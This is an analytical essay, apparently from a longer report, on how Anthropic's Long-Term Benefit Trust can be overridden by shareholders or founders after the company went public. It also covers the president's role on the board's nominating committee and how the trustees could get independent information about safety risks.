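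AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety practices, objected that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust under unpublished terms. It argued that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. If investors could abolish the trust whenever it cost them money, the directors it elected would keep their majority only as long as they never used it against investors' wishes.

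The only specific figures come from a weak source, Longterm Wiki, a reference site that relies on automated checks. According to its summary of an earlier version of Anthropic's charter, from about November 2025 holders of 85 per cent of the voting power could amend the charter to modify the trust. Another route required the approval of 75 per cent of the voting common stock held by the founders, perhaps with other conditions.

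It is doubtful that either threshold still applies. loops read the charter in force in early October 2026 and found no provision for shareholders to override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes. loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Anthropic then changed its shares again for the listing.

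If 85 per cent of the general vote were still enough, outside investors could not reach that threshold without the founders' 50.1 per cent. The founders would need about 70 per cent of the Class A votes to join them (34.9 ÷ 49.9). Amazon and Google, which together own about 28 per cent of the company's stock, would have no vote because their shares are Class N.

Mowshowitz read the prospectus and concluded that the founders, together with employees, can overrule the trust. His summary gives no percentage, and he may mean only the one seat that needs additional approval, or a broader power to change the trust. The broader power would make the trust least secure when it was most needed to check a popular chief executive, because the founders and staff would probably side with him.

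The case for some override is that trustees can also go wrong, and they choose their own successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who worked on the trust's design, calls the override "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees". Fried and Reiter worry about guardians whom nobody can remove. They consider Anthropic's arrangement better than OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors can end the trust, according to a Fortune (2026) report published before the new share structure became public.

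That argument is strongest when the people who can remove the trustees are not the people the trustees are supposed to check. Shareholders as a whole had mixed interests, and a very high threshold would have required broad agreement among them that the trust had failed. The founders are a much smaller group and include the chief executive. If they and the staff can now overrule the trust, Anthropic has made the trust less vulnerable to impatient investors but more vulnerable to the company's own managers. A six-month delay before any override took effect would protect the trust's directors during a dispute and still let shareholders end the arrangement if it failed.

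### The president on the nominating committee

Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee board nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", where one holder has most of the votes for directors. KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, and has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. She would not qualify as independent under Nasdaq's rules, both because she is an executive and because she is the chief executive's sister.

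The exemption exists because a controlling shareholder can usually protect its own interests and does not need a committee of outsiders to keep managers from choosing the board. This reasoning applies less well to Anthropic, where the controlling body has no money at stake and its members have other careers. It would probably benefit more than most owners from an independent committee that could find candidates and report concerns to it.

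In Anthropic's defence, the trust can elect its four directors without the committee's recommendation, and Amodei knows better than most outsiders what the board lacks. The committee is entitled to notice of new trustees but cannot veto them. Most of its work on the other three seats makes little difference, since the founders would decide those elections anyway.

But advance notice lets the president argue against a prospective trustee before the appointment. Her place on the committee matters even more for the board seat on which employees may vote, because the committee's objection reportedly triggers that vote. If the trustees tried to appoint a director who would dismiss her brother, Amodei could help decide whether employees had a chance to stop them. Anthropic could remove this conflict and still draw on her experience by making her a non-voting adviser to the committee, or at least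 by barring her from decisions about trustees and Class T directors.

The trust's directors have more weight on the board's safety and risk committee. In October, its only two members were Narasimhan and Liddell, both of whom the trust had elected.

### How much the trustees can know

Anthropic's trust avoids the main weakness of OpenAI's overlapping boards, which is that shared members would have to judge their own plans. The trustees don't approve budgets, contracts or releases, so they can conclude that the board has failed without admitting a mistake of their own, except perhaps in choosing the directors.

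The drawback is that the trustees have less direct access to information about the company. OpenAI's dual directors see the business's papers and can question its managers at board meetings. Anthropic's trustees advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially about AI's risks, so they have some access too. But much of what they know must come from those leaders, or from directors whose performance they are supposed to judge. A director might fail to tell them about a warning that a model was dangerous, either because he had missed it or because he didn't want to admit ignoring it.

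The trustees will not close this gap quickly through experience. Two of the four had served less than six months when Anthropic went public. They had to learn how a company with very large spending commitments worked while judging whether its directors were doing their job.

The trustees have a regular way to speak in public. Anthropic says its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is the first in an annual series on its progress towards its mission. The report ends with two pages of commentary from the trust. Such commentary is most useful if the trustees can check the company's account against another source.

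The trustees could get independent information without joining the board. One of them could attend its meetings as an observer, or the safety and risk committee could report directly to the trust. Hiring a small technical staff would help more, because an observer hears only what reaches the board. The staff could speak to Anthropic's researchers and read safety test results before management summarised them. The trustees would then have some basis for deciding whether to replace a board that saw no reason to act.
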